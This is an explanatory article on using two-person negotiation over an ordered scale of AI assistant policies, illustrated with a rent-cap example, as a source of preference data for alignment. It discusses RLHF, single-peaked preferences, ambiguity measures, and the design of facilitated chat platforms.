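# Two-person policy negotiation as a source of collective preference data for AI alignment

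## How human preferences reach a model, and what changes when two people negotiate

Two-person policy negotiation is a way of finding out how people want an AI system to behave. Two people who disagree each mark a position on a short ordered list of policies, talk, and try to settle on a position that both accept. Their marked positions, their conversation and any agreement they reach can then be used to train a model or to help write the rules it follows. The method is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. But people want different things, and the standard way to collect their preferences is to have each person answer alone.

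### From a rater's choice to a reward model

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then shape its behaviour, largely with *preference data*, which are recorded human choices or ratings used to derive a training target. The dominant technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, human raters rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several people rated the same output, the developers combine their ratings, for instance by majority rule. Third, they fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores any output by the same criterion. Finally, they use these scores to adjust the first model so that outputs that score better become more likely.

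A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks which is better, often with a degree of preference on a five- or eight-point scale. Much of that detail is then lost. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that in early work with an eight-point scale, developers still reduced each rating to a binary preference for one answer over the other. Both answers may be wrong, so a preference shows only that the rater judged one better than the other.

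To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score *r* and ties the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B to the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored option a chance of about 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Fitting it means adjusting it to give the highest possible probability to the choices raters made. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

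### The written route

Developers can also start from a *constitution*, a written list of principles that they train a model to follow. Lambert describes two ways in which Constitutional AI, the method that the company Anthropic introduced, uses this list. In one, the model answers a prompt, checks the answer against a principle, revises it, and repeats the process with further principles; the developers then train on the final versions. In the other, a model reads two answers together with some of the principles and picks the answer that fits them better. These picks replace human choices, and the rest of RLHF runs as before. Training with a constitution can therefore still use comparisons, but the human judgment comes earlier, when somebody decides what the principles should be.

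Company staff mostly write the documents that set out how a model should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, including to rank possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an internal process in which any employee can propose a change and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. Outsiders have had some influence. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review model behaviour in value-laden areas. Where their preferences diverged from the Spec, OpenAI clarified or changed the text on some points and left it as it was on others, citing practical difficulties.

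### What a solitary rater leaves out

Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers. In about 39% of the pairs, raters split over which answer was better and at least one of them saw more than a slight difference.

The effect of such a split depends on when the developers combine the votes. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose answer A and 40 choose B. If the developers take the majority verdict first, A wins, and the pair looks the same as one on which all the raters agreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research showing that models then earn the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not raters agree. If the developers keep every vote instead, the formula above gives A a lead of ln(60/40), about 0.41. This is better, but the lead would be the same if the raters were 100 undecided people who each picked A six times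 in ten, so the score can't be used to tell division from indecision.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on the raters' role, for which Coyne describes three models. If raters *extend* the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, disagreement is noise and it is sensible to average it away. If they supply *evidence*, a majority verdict may be enough to settle a plain fact, but an estimate of a community's standards should capture the spread of opinion. If they have *authority*, they act as a small legislature whose decisions give developers reason to comply, and how to combine their votes becomes a question of fairness. How an assistant should treat contested political questions seems to fall under community standards or authority, since it is hard to see why the designers' own view should be the benchmark.

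A choice made alone also comes without reasons. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early call for experiments on the human side of alignment, suggested that asking people directly which of two things they prefer may be less accurate than asking them in light of a particular argument. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up when asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, suggests discussion before labelling as one possible way to reduce such noise, but discussion could just as well replace one made-up answer with another.

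### The five steps

A concrete scale helps to show what a negotiation adds. Someone asks an AI assistant which side is right on a contested political issue, say a legal cap on rents. The assistant could do one of five things:

1. decline to discuss the matter;
2. give facts only, such as what the law is and how rents have moved;
3. give each side's arguments;
4. give the arguments and also say which are stronger;
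5. say which side is right.

This is an *ordered policy scale*, a short list of written policy options arranged from one extreme to the other. Existing rules also fit on the scale. For example, by default Anthropic wants Claude to feel free to discuss the general arguments on a topic like abortion but not to share its own opinion, which is roughly position 3.

Suppose Ruth thinks the assistant should stop at position 2, and Daniel wants it to go to position 5. In an ordinary comparison, each might see a facts-only answer next to one that names the winning side. Ruth picks the first and Daniel picks the second, so their votes cancel out. Their choices don't show what either of them thinks of positions 3 and 4. That will stay unknown unless another comparison includes such answers, and even then each will judge them without knowing what the other objects to.

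In the two-person format, Ruth and Daniel each begin by marking a *private position*, the option a person chooses alone. An organiser then matches them because their positions differ. In their conversation, each explains the choice, hears the other's objections and looks for an option the other might accept. The conversation ends either in a *joint position*, the option they declare as their agreement, or in a recorded failure to agree. They then separate, and each marks a second private position.

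Suppose they settle on position 3. Ruth feared that an assistant with millions of users would tilt elections, but she finds that a fair account of both sides does not worry her much. Daniel still thinks people deserve a judgment on the arguments, but he prefers position 3 to a bare list of facts. When they answer separately again, Ruth marks 3 and Daniel marks 4. The record now contains their starting positions, a transcript, the agreement and their final positions.

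The last step is easy to skip, but the joint position alone doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Another pair could also start at 2 and 5 and declare 3, then mark 2 and 5 again in private because neither person's view had changed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws a related distinction for language models, between revising a view on principled grounds and giving way under pressure. With people, the second private mark gives researchers some chance of telling the two apart, though a person may repeat the agreed number simply to seem consistent.

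Lambert puts the cost of a single piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, and in some cases above ten dollars per prompt. A negotiation will almost certainly cost more per data point, because it occupies two people for a whole conversation and yields one joint position. The extra content it provides has to justify the added cost.

Negotiation also doesn't remove the need to combine opinions. A thousand pairs produce a thousand joint positions, many of them different. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), who want public deliberation to steer powerful AI systems, concede that turning many people's wills into one decision requires an aggregation rule, and they decline to say which rule is right. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority to decide for everyone else, and that any such authority would have to come from a random or representative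 group together with the developers' consent. The same presumably holds for Ruth and Daniel. Their agreement binds nobody, and it matters only as one of many from a well-chosen population, if a negotiated position should count as a preference at all.

### What the format is not

The "pair" in policy negotiation is two people judging a rule that would govern many texts, whereas in a standard pairwise comparison it is two texts judged by one person. Coyne notes that the wording of a rater's task also matters, because asking whether most people would find an answer offensive prompts raters to report what others think, while asking whether the system should be able to produce it prompts them to decide. Choosing any option on a policy scale is also a decision about what the system should do.

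Debate, as an alignment method, also involves two parties. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes it as a zero-sum game in which two AI agents argue for rival answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that the most convincing argument will be the true one. Ruth and Daniel have no judge, and neither wins by out-arguing the other if they don't reach an agreement. There may also be no true answer, since people who agree on every fact about rent caps can still want different things from an assistant.

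Haggling over goods is closer, and language model researchers have studied it for longer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) traces that work back to Deal or No Deal, a 2017 collection of bargaining dialogues between people. According to *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the collection holds about 5,000 dialogues in which two people divide books, hats and balls. The researchers told each participant privately what the items were worth, and set the values so that all the items together were worth 10 points to either person. They therefore knew in advance what everybody wanted, which nobody knows about Ruth and Daniel. Disputes can also be role-played, and *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) analyses 248 conversations in which people played a buyer and a seller in a dispute over a jersey, negotiating over a refund, a bad review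 and an apology.

Two people who value hats and books differently can swap and both gain. Ruth and Daniel have nothing to swap on a single scale, because between 2 and 5, every step towards Daniel is a step away from Ruth. The same is true of a buyer and seller haggling over one price, but they are bargaining over their own money. A policy for an AI assistant applies to millions of other people, so Ruth and Daniel are largely bargaining over what strangers will read. Stanford's chapter calls preferences about what happens to others "nosy" and observes that most classical theory of collective choice assumes people have none.

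Group deliberation covers the same kinds of policy questions as two-person negotiation but involves more people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) draws on a 2023 British experiment with 1,034 participants. Groups of about five spent some twenty minutes on a question such as the minimum wage. They wrote opinions, made a first choice among statements drafted by a language model, criticised them, and selected a final group statement. The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups to revise, follows the same general pattern. A group of five can settle a matter by three votes to two, whereas two people can reach an agreement only if both consent. The group also produces a paragraph of prose, which is richer than a position on a scale but much harder to combine across groups.

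No model appears to have been trained on a released dataset of positions that human pairs negotiated on an ordered scale, so the evidence about the format comes from work on its separate parts. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) used models as negotiators and 1,100 synthetic dilemmas. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) involved real people, but only two students, who accepted compromise texts on sustainable development that language models wrote for them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) comes closest in how it matched participants, though they were simulated adults. It paired those who had rated a Canadian AI policy 1 to 3 on a six-point scale with those who had rated it 4 to 6, and gave each agent up to five turns to discuss the policy. Such pairs were possible for only 9 of the 20 policies, because the other 11 did not have agents on both sides.

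## Building an ordered scale of policy positions

Ruth and Daniel could compromise on position 3 because both saw it as between 2 and 5. Numbering a list of policies from 1 to 5 doesn't make it an ordered scale unless the people using it also see the policies in that order.

Some policies have an obvious order. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of the field, gives the examples of a parliament choosing a tax rate and housemates setting a thermostat. With written policies, the organiser has to name what increases from one option to the next. On the five-step scale, the assistant goes further towards taking a side at each step, and each step roughly adds something to the one before. The wording of position 5, "say which side is right", needs a small change because it doesn't specify whether the assistant still gives the arguments. Someone might prefer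 position 4 only because they want to see the reasoning.

### Single-peaked preferences

Preferences are *single-peaked* when each person has one ideal position, the option they would choose if they decided alone, and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. That is, if option *b* lies between a person's ideal position and option *a*, the person prefers *b* to *a*.

Ruth's ideal position is 2. If her preferences are single-peaked, she prefers 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. Her second choice could be 1 or 3, because single-peakedness doesn't determine how she ranks options on opposite sides of her ideal position. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, but only 16 of those rankings are single-peaked for a given order of the options on the scale.

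Miriam thinks an assistant should either answer the question or stay out of it, so she ranks the options 5, 1, 4, 3, 2. A man who cares most about balance might also break the pattern by ranking 3 first and 1 above 2, because he suspects that whoever picks the facts will slant them.

People like Miriam can be common. *Do Something Politics and Double Peaked Policy Preferences* reports national surveys in which many Americans preferred both the liberal and the conservative policy to a moderate status quo. They wanted the government to do something about a problem and would accept either policy. The pattern was weaker on issues where people disagreed about the goal itself, and stronger when events made a problem seem more serious.

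A pilot in which people rank all the options can show how well an order fits. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used rankings from nine Deliberative Polls, weekend events at which random samples of citizens discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. For each issue, it identified the order that fitted the most participants and reported the share who fitted it. In New Haven, 132 people ranked four ways for towns to share property-tax revenue, running from full local control to a state requirement to share. About 52% fitted the best order before the weekend and 80% after it, and both times the best order was the expected one. In two Texas polls, people ranked five goals for electricity supply, such as low cost and environmental quality. About 24% fitted the best order beforehand, rising to 33% in one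 poll and 36% in the other. Even if people ranked five options at random, the best order would fit at least 13% of them.

The New Haven options describe degrees of one thing, which List and colleagues suggest gives them a more natural order than separate goals would have. Discussion also seems to have helped. Half of the participants discussed tax sharing first and half discussed it second, and in each half most or all of the improvement in fit came around the time of that discussion. Growing agreement alone does not explain this, since first choices became more concentrated on only 4 of the 13 issues in the study. But a weekend with experts is much more than one conversation between two people, and the average fit did not improve on the three issues that the public already knew well.

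If many people's preferences do not fit the order, the organiser can split the question into two scales, one for how readily the assistant discusses contested issues and another for how far it judges them once it does. Miriam's preferences are single-peaked on the second scale, because she likes a verdict best and each further step away from it less. But her answer on the first scale depends on the second, because she wants the assistant to discuss rent caps only if it will say who is right. The organiser would have to settle the second question first, or ask for her view under each possible result. With two scales, Ruth could also give way on one in return for getting her way on the other, and the pair's joint positions would then partly reflect that trade.

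The organiser can instead drop the order, have everyone rank the five policies, and treat them as a plain list. No policy then counts as "between" two others, so the organiser loses results that depend on the order, such as the special standing of the median position. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) considers a third option, requiring single-peaked answers from everyone, and concedes that this forces some people to misreport. Asking for a single mark has nearly the same effect, because anyone who sees only Miriam's 5 will assume that she prefers 4 to 1.

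### Why 3.5 is not a policy

The scale is *ordinal*, meaning that its numbers show only the order of the options. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal gaps between numbers also represent equal differences. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) notes that voters can agree on an order and still disagree about the distances between options. Ruth may see the step from 3 to 4 as the largest because the assistant begins to judge at 4, while Daniel may see a larger step from 4 to 5.

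Ruth's 2 and Daniel's 5 have a mean of 3.5, but the scale has no policy at 3.5. Position 4 differs from position 3 by adding a judgment on the arguments, which the assistant either gives or doesn't. An organiser could invent a policy to fit, such as having the assistant judge the arguments in half of all conversations, but neither Ruth nor Daniel marked that policy, and both might dislike it.

Even a comparison of two means can mislead if the steps between policies are unequal. Suppose three people in one town mark 3, 3 and 3, and three in another mark 2, 2 and 4. The means are 3 and about 2.7, so the first town seems to want more judgment from the assistant. If the five policies are renumbered 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 to allow for a large step after the third, the same marks give means of 3 and about 3.7, and the second town appears to want more. The first town's median is higher under both numberings,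 because medians depend only on the order of the policies. Any measure that subtracts one position from another, such as how far a pair has moved, also assumes equal steps.

### A scale of policies or a scale of agreement

Surveys more often present one statement and ask how far people agree with it. Suppose the statement is that an assistant should give each side's arguments and stop there. Before they talk, Ruth disagrees because she thinks this goes too far, and Daniel disagrees because he thinks it doesn't go far enough. An analyst who saw only these two identical answers would probably discard the policy they later settle on. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, point out that standard methods for estimating a person's position from such answers assume that agreement only rises or only falls along the scale, so they go wrong when people at opposite ends give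 the same answer for conflicting reasons.

People near the middle of a scale cause a different problem because they can reject both a statement and its reverse. *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* gives the example of someone who is neither tall nor short and can logically reject both descriptions. In its empirical study, answers to a statement and its reverse conflicted most among people who scored near the middle on a trait. Someone whose ideal position is 3 could likewise reject both "the assistant should judge the arguments" and "the assistant should keep to the facts".

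A mark on a policy scale shows which of the listed options a person prefers, while an agreement rating shows how much the person favours one policy, without specifying the alternative. Ratings are better for sorting through many unrelated proposals. In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 346 Americans how far they favoured policies from a list of 195, coded the seven possible answers from −3 to 3, and kept the 95 policies with an average above 1 among people on the left, in the centre and on the right. (Those averages also assume that the steps between answers are equal.) But a person can favour two policies that exclude each other, and then the ratings don't settle the choice between them. Rating all five options would reveal Miriam's dip in the middle, but would take five questions instead of one.

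### What to ask besides a position

If Ruth marks 2 on the scale, the organiser still doesn't know whether she would accept 3. To find out, the organiser needs her *acceptance range*, which is the set of options she would accept rather than have the *default outcome*, which takes effect if the pair fails to agree.

Suppose the assistant will decline to discuss rent caps (position 1) unless the pair agrees on another position. Ruth prefers 2 and 3 to declining but finds 4 worse, so her range is 1 to 3. Daniel prefers every other position to declining, so both would be better off agreeing on 2 or 3. If the default were position 5, Daniel would accept nothing else, and the pair would have little to discuss. People therefore need to know the default before they can give a meaningful range.

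The organiser can also use the range to check the order without asking for a full ranking. If preferences are single-peaked, the acceptable options form an unbroken stretch, because anything between two acceptable options is at least as good as the worse of them. If Miriam ticks 1 and 5 but not 3, her preferences aren't single-peaked on this order. However, an unbroken range doesn't prove that someone's preferences are single-peaked.

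People can like a policy without caring much about it, so strength of feeling needs a separate question. In a second survey, Travis M. asked 551 people both how far they favoured a policy and whether a candidate's support for it would make them want to vote for that candidate. A stricter method gives each person a fixed number of units to divide among several questions. The units used on a question equal the square of the votes cast on it, so three votes use nine units. This method needs several questions because it measures strength of feeling by how many units people use on one question at the expense of the others.

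The organiser should also ask people why they chose their mark. Ruth's mark at 2 comes from her worry about elections. Another person might mark 2 because they doubt that a model can weigh arguments competently, and would move to 4 if models proved good at it. A mark at 3 may reflect a commitment to balance or no opinion at all, so "no view" should be a separate answer.

### How the layout shifts answers

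The design of a rating scale can strongly affect answers, as Höhne and Krebs (2020) note in introducing *Mismatching middle options*, their study of how a poorly matched middle option affects measured attitudes in smartphone surveys. On a policy scale, some effects are arithmetic. If the organiser removed position 5, Daniel would have to mark 4, and his distance from Ruth would fall from three steps to two without any change in his views. Adding a sixth option, in which the assistant urges the user to act on its verdict, would make position 5 look less extreme and might draw people towards it.

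The number of options affects how easily pairs agree. With only "decline", "give the arguments" and "say who is right", many people with different views would start at the same position, leaving the organiser fewer pairs to match. Ten options could lead pairs to spend their time on differences that no user would notice in an answer.

Supporting text can shift people's answers. In the second survey, Travis M. showed a random group of participants two arguments for and two against each policy. Their answers to the voting question averaged 0.16 points lower than other participants' on the scale from −3 to 3 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). The effect is small, but the arguments were balanced, and a one-sided argument in one option's description could have a larger effect. It seems better to keep arguments out of the options and leave them to the conversation.

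Labelling one option as the current rule could push answers towards it or away from it. Cautious people may favour it because it is familiar. Where people think current policy is failing, survey evidence on double-peaked preferences suggests that some will prefer options on both sides of it, though those surveys studied opinions of the status quo and did not test a label. An organiser can measure the label's effect by omitting it for a random half of participants and comparing the two groups' first private positions. The same design can test the effects of the end points and the order of the list.

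### Options that two people read differently

Ruth and Daniel might both accept "facts only" and still expect different behavior from the assistant. If it tells a user that most economists expect rent caps to reduce new building, Ruth may see this as a fact about economists and Daniel may see it as a verdict on rent caps.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply a policy to concrete cases. For each case, a rater says whether the policy permits it and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it. "Permits" and "does not prohibit" give a score of 1, the opposite answers give 0, and answers that don't fit together give 0.5. If the average score across raters is $\bar{x}$, their disagreement on that case is

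$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$$

*d* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when raters split evenly. If 24 of 30 raters score a case 1 and the other six score it 0, *d* is 0.64. The ambiguity of the policy is the average of *d* over all the cases. A case that every rater scores 0.5 also gets the maximum, so text that nobody knows how to apply counts as ambiguous too.

Their minimal example has two policies, four cases and two raters, each of whom stands for a way of reading the rules:

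| Case | Policy A, rater 1 | Policy A, rater 2 | Policy B, rater 1 | Policy B, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permitted | permitted | permitted | not permitted |
| 2 | not permitted | not permitted | permitted | not permitted |
| 3 | permitted | permitted | not permitted | permitted |
| 4 | not permitted | not permitted | not permitted | permitted |

The raters agree on every case under policy A, which scores 0, and on none under policy B, which scores 1, even though A uses vague language and B sounds concrete. They disagree under B because they understand a central term differently. "Stronger" in position 4 could be such a term, if one person judges arguments about rent caps by their effect on housing supply and another by what tenants deserve. When Dong and colleagues expanded the example to 20 policies, language models that rated the wording directly put the policies in nearly the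 reverse order. They designed the set to expose that weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary rules.

Another test used human raters, with 20 policies on campus speech and 20 real controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. Scores from raters simulated by a language model had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. That might be good enough for a first screening of draft options, but people should judge the final wording. Scores are comparable only when the cases and raters are the same, so all five positions should be judged on the same cases.

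A pair might still like a vague option because each person could read it in their own way. Dong and colleagues studied four public discussions on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's short statements, and found that vaguer statements were not consistently more likely to win support from both main opinion groups. Vaguer group statements written by the Habermas Machine received fewer strong agreements and more mild or neutral answers, while disagreement hardly changed. In both analyses, simulated raters scored ambiguity and each participant judged alone. Two people who need a joint position before their time runs out may find vagueness more attractive.

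### Free text instead of a scale

People could instead describe the policy they want in their own words. They would not need to agree on how to order the positions, and nobody would have to reduce a conditional view to one of five options. But the organiser would then have to work out how far apart the answers are. A common tool for this is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers.

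Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, found that ordinary embeddings mostly capture similarity in meaning and wording rather than whether the same person would support both statements. In one example, the original statement says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A copy that changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a statement that took the original side in different words had only 0.82. The usual similarity score adds closeness in stance to closeness in everything else, with equal weight. In real debates, people on the same side tend to use the same language, which hides the problem.

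Blair and colleagues tested embeddings on 11 datasets from real deliberations. Given a participant's own text, the best ordinary embedding identified which of two other statements the participant had rated higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 48% on 875 examples rewritten so that stance and wording conflicted, and three other widely used embeddings scored between 6% and 27%. Training on similar examples raised the best embedding's accuracy to 80% on the rewritten examples, but only to about 69% on the real data.

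Learning from participants' votes on each topic worked better, with about 78% correct on the real data. This method assumes that people like a statement less the further it is from their own, as with single-peaked preferences but in many dimensions. Accuracy improved until the method used about 20 dimensions, so everything people say about a topic is unlikely to fit on one line. A policy scale covers a much narrower question, and people mark their positions on it directly. Even with votes to learn from, the embedding got more than a fifth of the comparisons wrong, so free text seems more useful for explaining a person's mark than for replacing it.

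## Running the two-person negotiation

Once the scale is ready, the organiser has to decide what happens between the participants' first and last private marks. The closest existing system to this is probably Sway, a chat platform that pairs students who disagree.

### Sway

In *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement (guest post)*, Cullen and DiBella describe Sway, the platform they built at Carnegie Mellon University. An instructor enters topics, and Sway collects each student's opinion and looks for a partner who disagrees. In *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin*, Jones reports that students in one class of 22 rated their agreement with several statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then chatted by text with a classmate who held an opposing view.

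An AI facilitator called Guide joins every chat. It asks hard questions, points out unstated assumptions, supplies facts and tries to calm tense moments. When a student writes something hostile, Sway suggests a more respectful wording, and Guide steps in if the student rejects it. After the chat, each student takes a quiz on their partner's arguments.

The published results come from the developers and their partner, Heterodox Academy, which promotes open inquiry at universities. According to Heterodox Academy's *Sway*, more than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions have used the platform. After one 30-minute conversation, the share of students with extreme positions fell by 23%, and 56% of those who began at an extreme ended with a more moderate view. Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that about 45% of students say they changed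 their mind about something, and that opinions end about 1.5 points closer together on a seven-point scale.

These figures compare students with their own earlier answers, not with students who had no conversation. Someone who starts at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards, so even random changes in answers would look like moderation.

Sway also has a different purpose from policy negotiation. Dan Stone, who taught the class of 22, told Jones that the point was respect and understanding, not changing minds. The students don't have to agree on anything, so Sway produces two private positions and a transcript but no joint position. Heterodox Academy says that student data is never used to train commercial models and that students opt in to research. An organiser who wants to train a model on the conversations should ask participants for permission specifically for training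 before the conversations start.

### Reading and reflection

Both people should read the same short text before negotiating. Ruth and Daniel are choosing a rule for an assistant, so they need examples of its behavior more than a briefing on rent caps. Five sample answers to the same user question, one for each position, would give them most of what they need.

People can also think the issue through before they discuss it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a neutral primer on one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, and gave a position. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasoning and how opponents might think, without arguing for a side. Others answered similar questions alone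 in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text.

A language model scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their views and how they treated counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. The gain over the video groups was 0.38 when members held opposing views and disappeared when they didn't. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussion, and it left people's positions slightly more extreme than the video did.

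During those seven minutes, before the discussion began, 30% of chatbot users changed their answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, the average total change was similar in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points. Reflecting with the chatbot seems to have made some of the change happen earlier without increasing the total.

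An organiser who first recorded people's private positions after such an exercise would therefore miss part of the change. It is safer to record them both before and after the reflection. At the start, Li and colleagues asked only for a position, because further questions could have prompted people to reflect. For the same reason, questions about someone's acceptance range or reasons should come after the first position is recorded.

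### What each person knows about the partner

The organiser could tell Ruth nothing about Daniel, or tell her his position, name or political party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of party with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Each discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers presented the chatbot as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and separately made it agree or disagree with the participant.

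The researchers measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, using ratings from 0 to 100. The gap averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them, a chatbot from the other party that agreed reduced the gap by 5.3 points, and one from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed reduced it by 3.0, but that effect disappeared when the researchers kept only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. None of the conditions noticeably changed how extreme people's own positions were, and most of the effects were gone a month later.

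Only the two disagreeing conditions resemble a pair that an organiser has matched for disagreement. In those conditions, satisfaction with the conversation fell by similar amounts (0.80 and 0.71 points) whichever party the chatbot represented, so people seem to dislike the disagreement itself. Every condition named a party, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the party helps. I expect it would help a little, because a party label gives Ruth little information about what Daniel wants from an assistant and encourages her to guess the rest.

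The organiser should state Daniel's position outright, because it is more useful than his name. Even after several exchanges with the chatbot, only 1,456 of the 1,983 participants passed the check on whether they had understood its stance. The Bowdoin class encouraged real names, which suits classmates who will meet again, but strangers can use pseudonyms.

### Text or video, and for how long

Sway and both experiments described above used text, and none of them compared it with video. Text gives the organiser an immediate transcript and hides age, accent and appearance. It also favours people who type quickly and write well.

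One reader of Cullen and DiBella's post objected that communicating by text shields students from everything that makes disagreement in person difficult. Cullen replied with feedback from students who found it easier to express an opinion when they weren't face to face and had time to compose it. The objection has some force against a teaching tool but less against a method of collecting preferences, because the organiser wants people to say what they think and doesn't need to train them for harder conversations.

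Negotiating by text makes it easier for participants to paste in answers from a language model, which would defeat the purpose of collecting human preferences. Sway disables copying and pasting, and its developers say this has almost eliminated the problem, although participants can still retype a model's answer.

There is little evidence on how long the negotiation should last, apart from what others have done. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people typically took about 30 seconds to read a message and 30 to 45 seconds to write one. If two people take turns at that pace, each can send eight to ten messages in 20 minutes. Four exchanges would take about nine minutes, which seems short for explaining two positions and then working through the options between them.

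### Understand, persuade or agree

The organiser can tell a pair to understand each other, to persuade each other or to reach an agreement. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared two styles of conversation in an experiment with 527 Americans. Of these, 469 talked to a chatbot that either debated to win or looked for common ground, and 58 wrote essays alone. Some participants argued for their own view and others had to argue against it.

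For people who defended their own view, as Ruth and Daniel would, whether they discussed or debated made no significant difference to how they felt about the other side. For people who argued against their own view, discussion worked better than debate by 0.26 standard deviations. This is mildly reassuring about competitive instructions, but two people who have both been told to win might lose their tempers, which a chatbot doesn't. The experiment also measured attitudes towards opponents and didn't require anyone to agree on a policy.

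Telling participants to persuade each other gives Ruth no reason to consider position 3 or 4, and telling them to understand each other doesn't produce a joint position. Telling them to agree does, but some people will agree without meaning it. A reasonable compromise is to split the conversation, so that participants first try to understand each other and then look for an agreement.

When Sway can't find an opponent for someone, it may pair two students who agree and pick one at random to play devil's advocate. Policy negotiation shouldn't copy this, because one person would be bargaining for a policy they don't want, and the joint position would reflect that. People also don't reliably play the part. When Zhu and colleagues told participants to argue against their own view, 17% failed to do so. It is better to keep an unmatched person's private position and skip the conversation.

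### The default, the pay and the way out

The default outcome limits what each person would accept, and it can also give one of them more leverage. If the assistant will decline to discuss rent caps unless they agree, Daniel has much more to lose than Ruth, so she can hold out for position 2. A default of 3 would leave them stuck, because any move away from it makes one of them worse off. The organiser could instead make the default a random draw between their two private positions, which favours neither person in advance. A pilot can measure the default's practical effect by giving different defaults to different pairs.

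A default that never takes effect may not motivate anyone, so the organiser could promise to pick one pair at random and configure a test version of the assistant according to that pair's result, whether that is a joint position or the default.

Paying people to agree would be a mistake, because with a few dollars at stake, Ruth and Daniel could declare 3 in the first minute and leave with their views unchanged. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested a different bonus. They offered some participants £1 for changing the chatbot's mind or showing it its blind spots. The offer didn't improve feelings towards the other side among people who argued against their own view, though they reported somewhat more empathy. Base pay was already about £18 an hour, which may have reduced the bonus's effect.

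Even with flat pay, people have a reason to agree quickly if they can leave as soon as they do. Zhu and colleagues discarded 27% of completed first sessions after quality checks, and they point out that a fixed fee encourages people to rush. Every pair should therefore stay for the same total time, whether or not they reach an agreement.

Either person should also be able to end the search for an agreement easily, without giving a reason. Diana Mutz, a political scientist quoted in Bowdoin's *Dialogue Resources for Faculty*, thinks people will never reach consensus on everything and need ways to move forward without it. The organiser should record deliberate endings separately from dropped connections and partners who walked away, since only the deliberate endings are evidence about the policies.

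The instructions should tell participants that their second private mark need not match the agreement. A third mark some weeks later would show whether any change lasted. In the chatbot experiment, the effects that faded within a month were mostly on feelings about parties, so they are weak evidence about whether a changed position would also fade.

### Should an AI guide take part?

One reason to use a guide is cost. In the discussion under the post, Cullen says that his course on controversial topics needed a 16-person teaching team and about $40,000 in wages for assistants and graders, and that most student discussions still went partly unsupervised. Human facilitators for thousands of pairs would cost far more. A guide can also draw out a quiet participant or stop two people from talking past each other.

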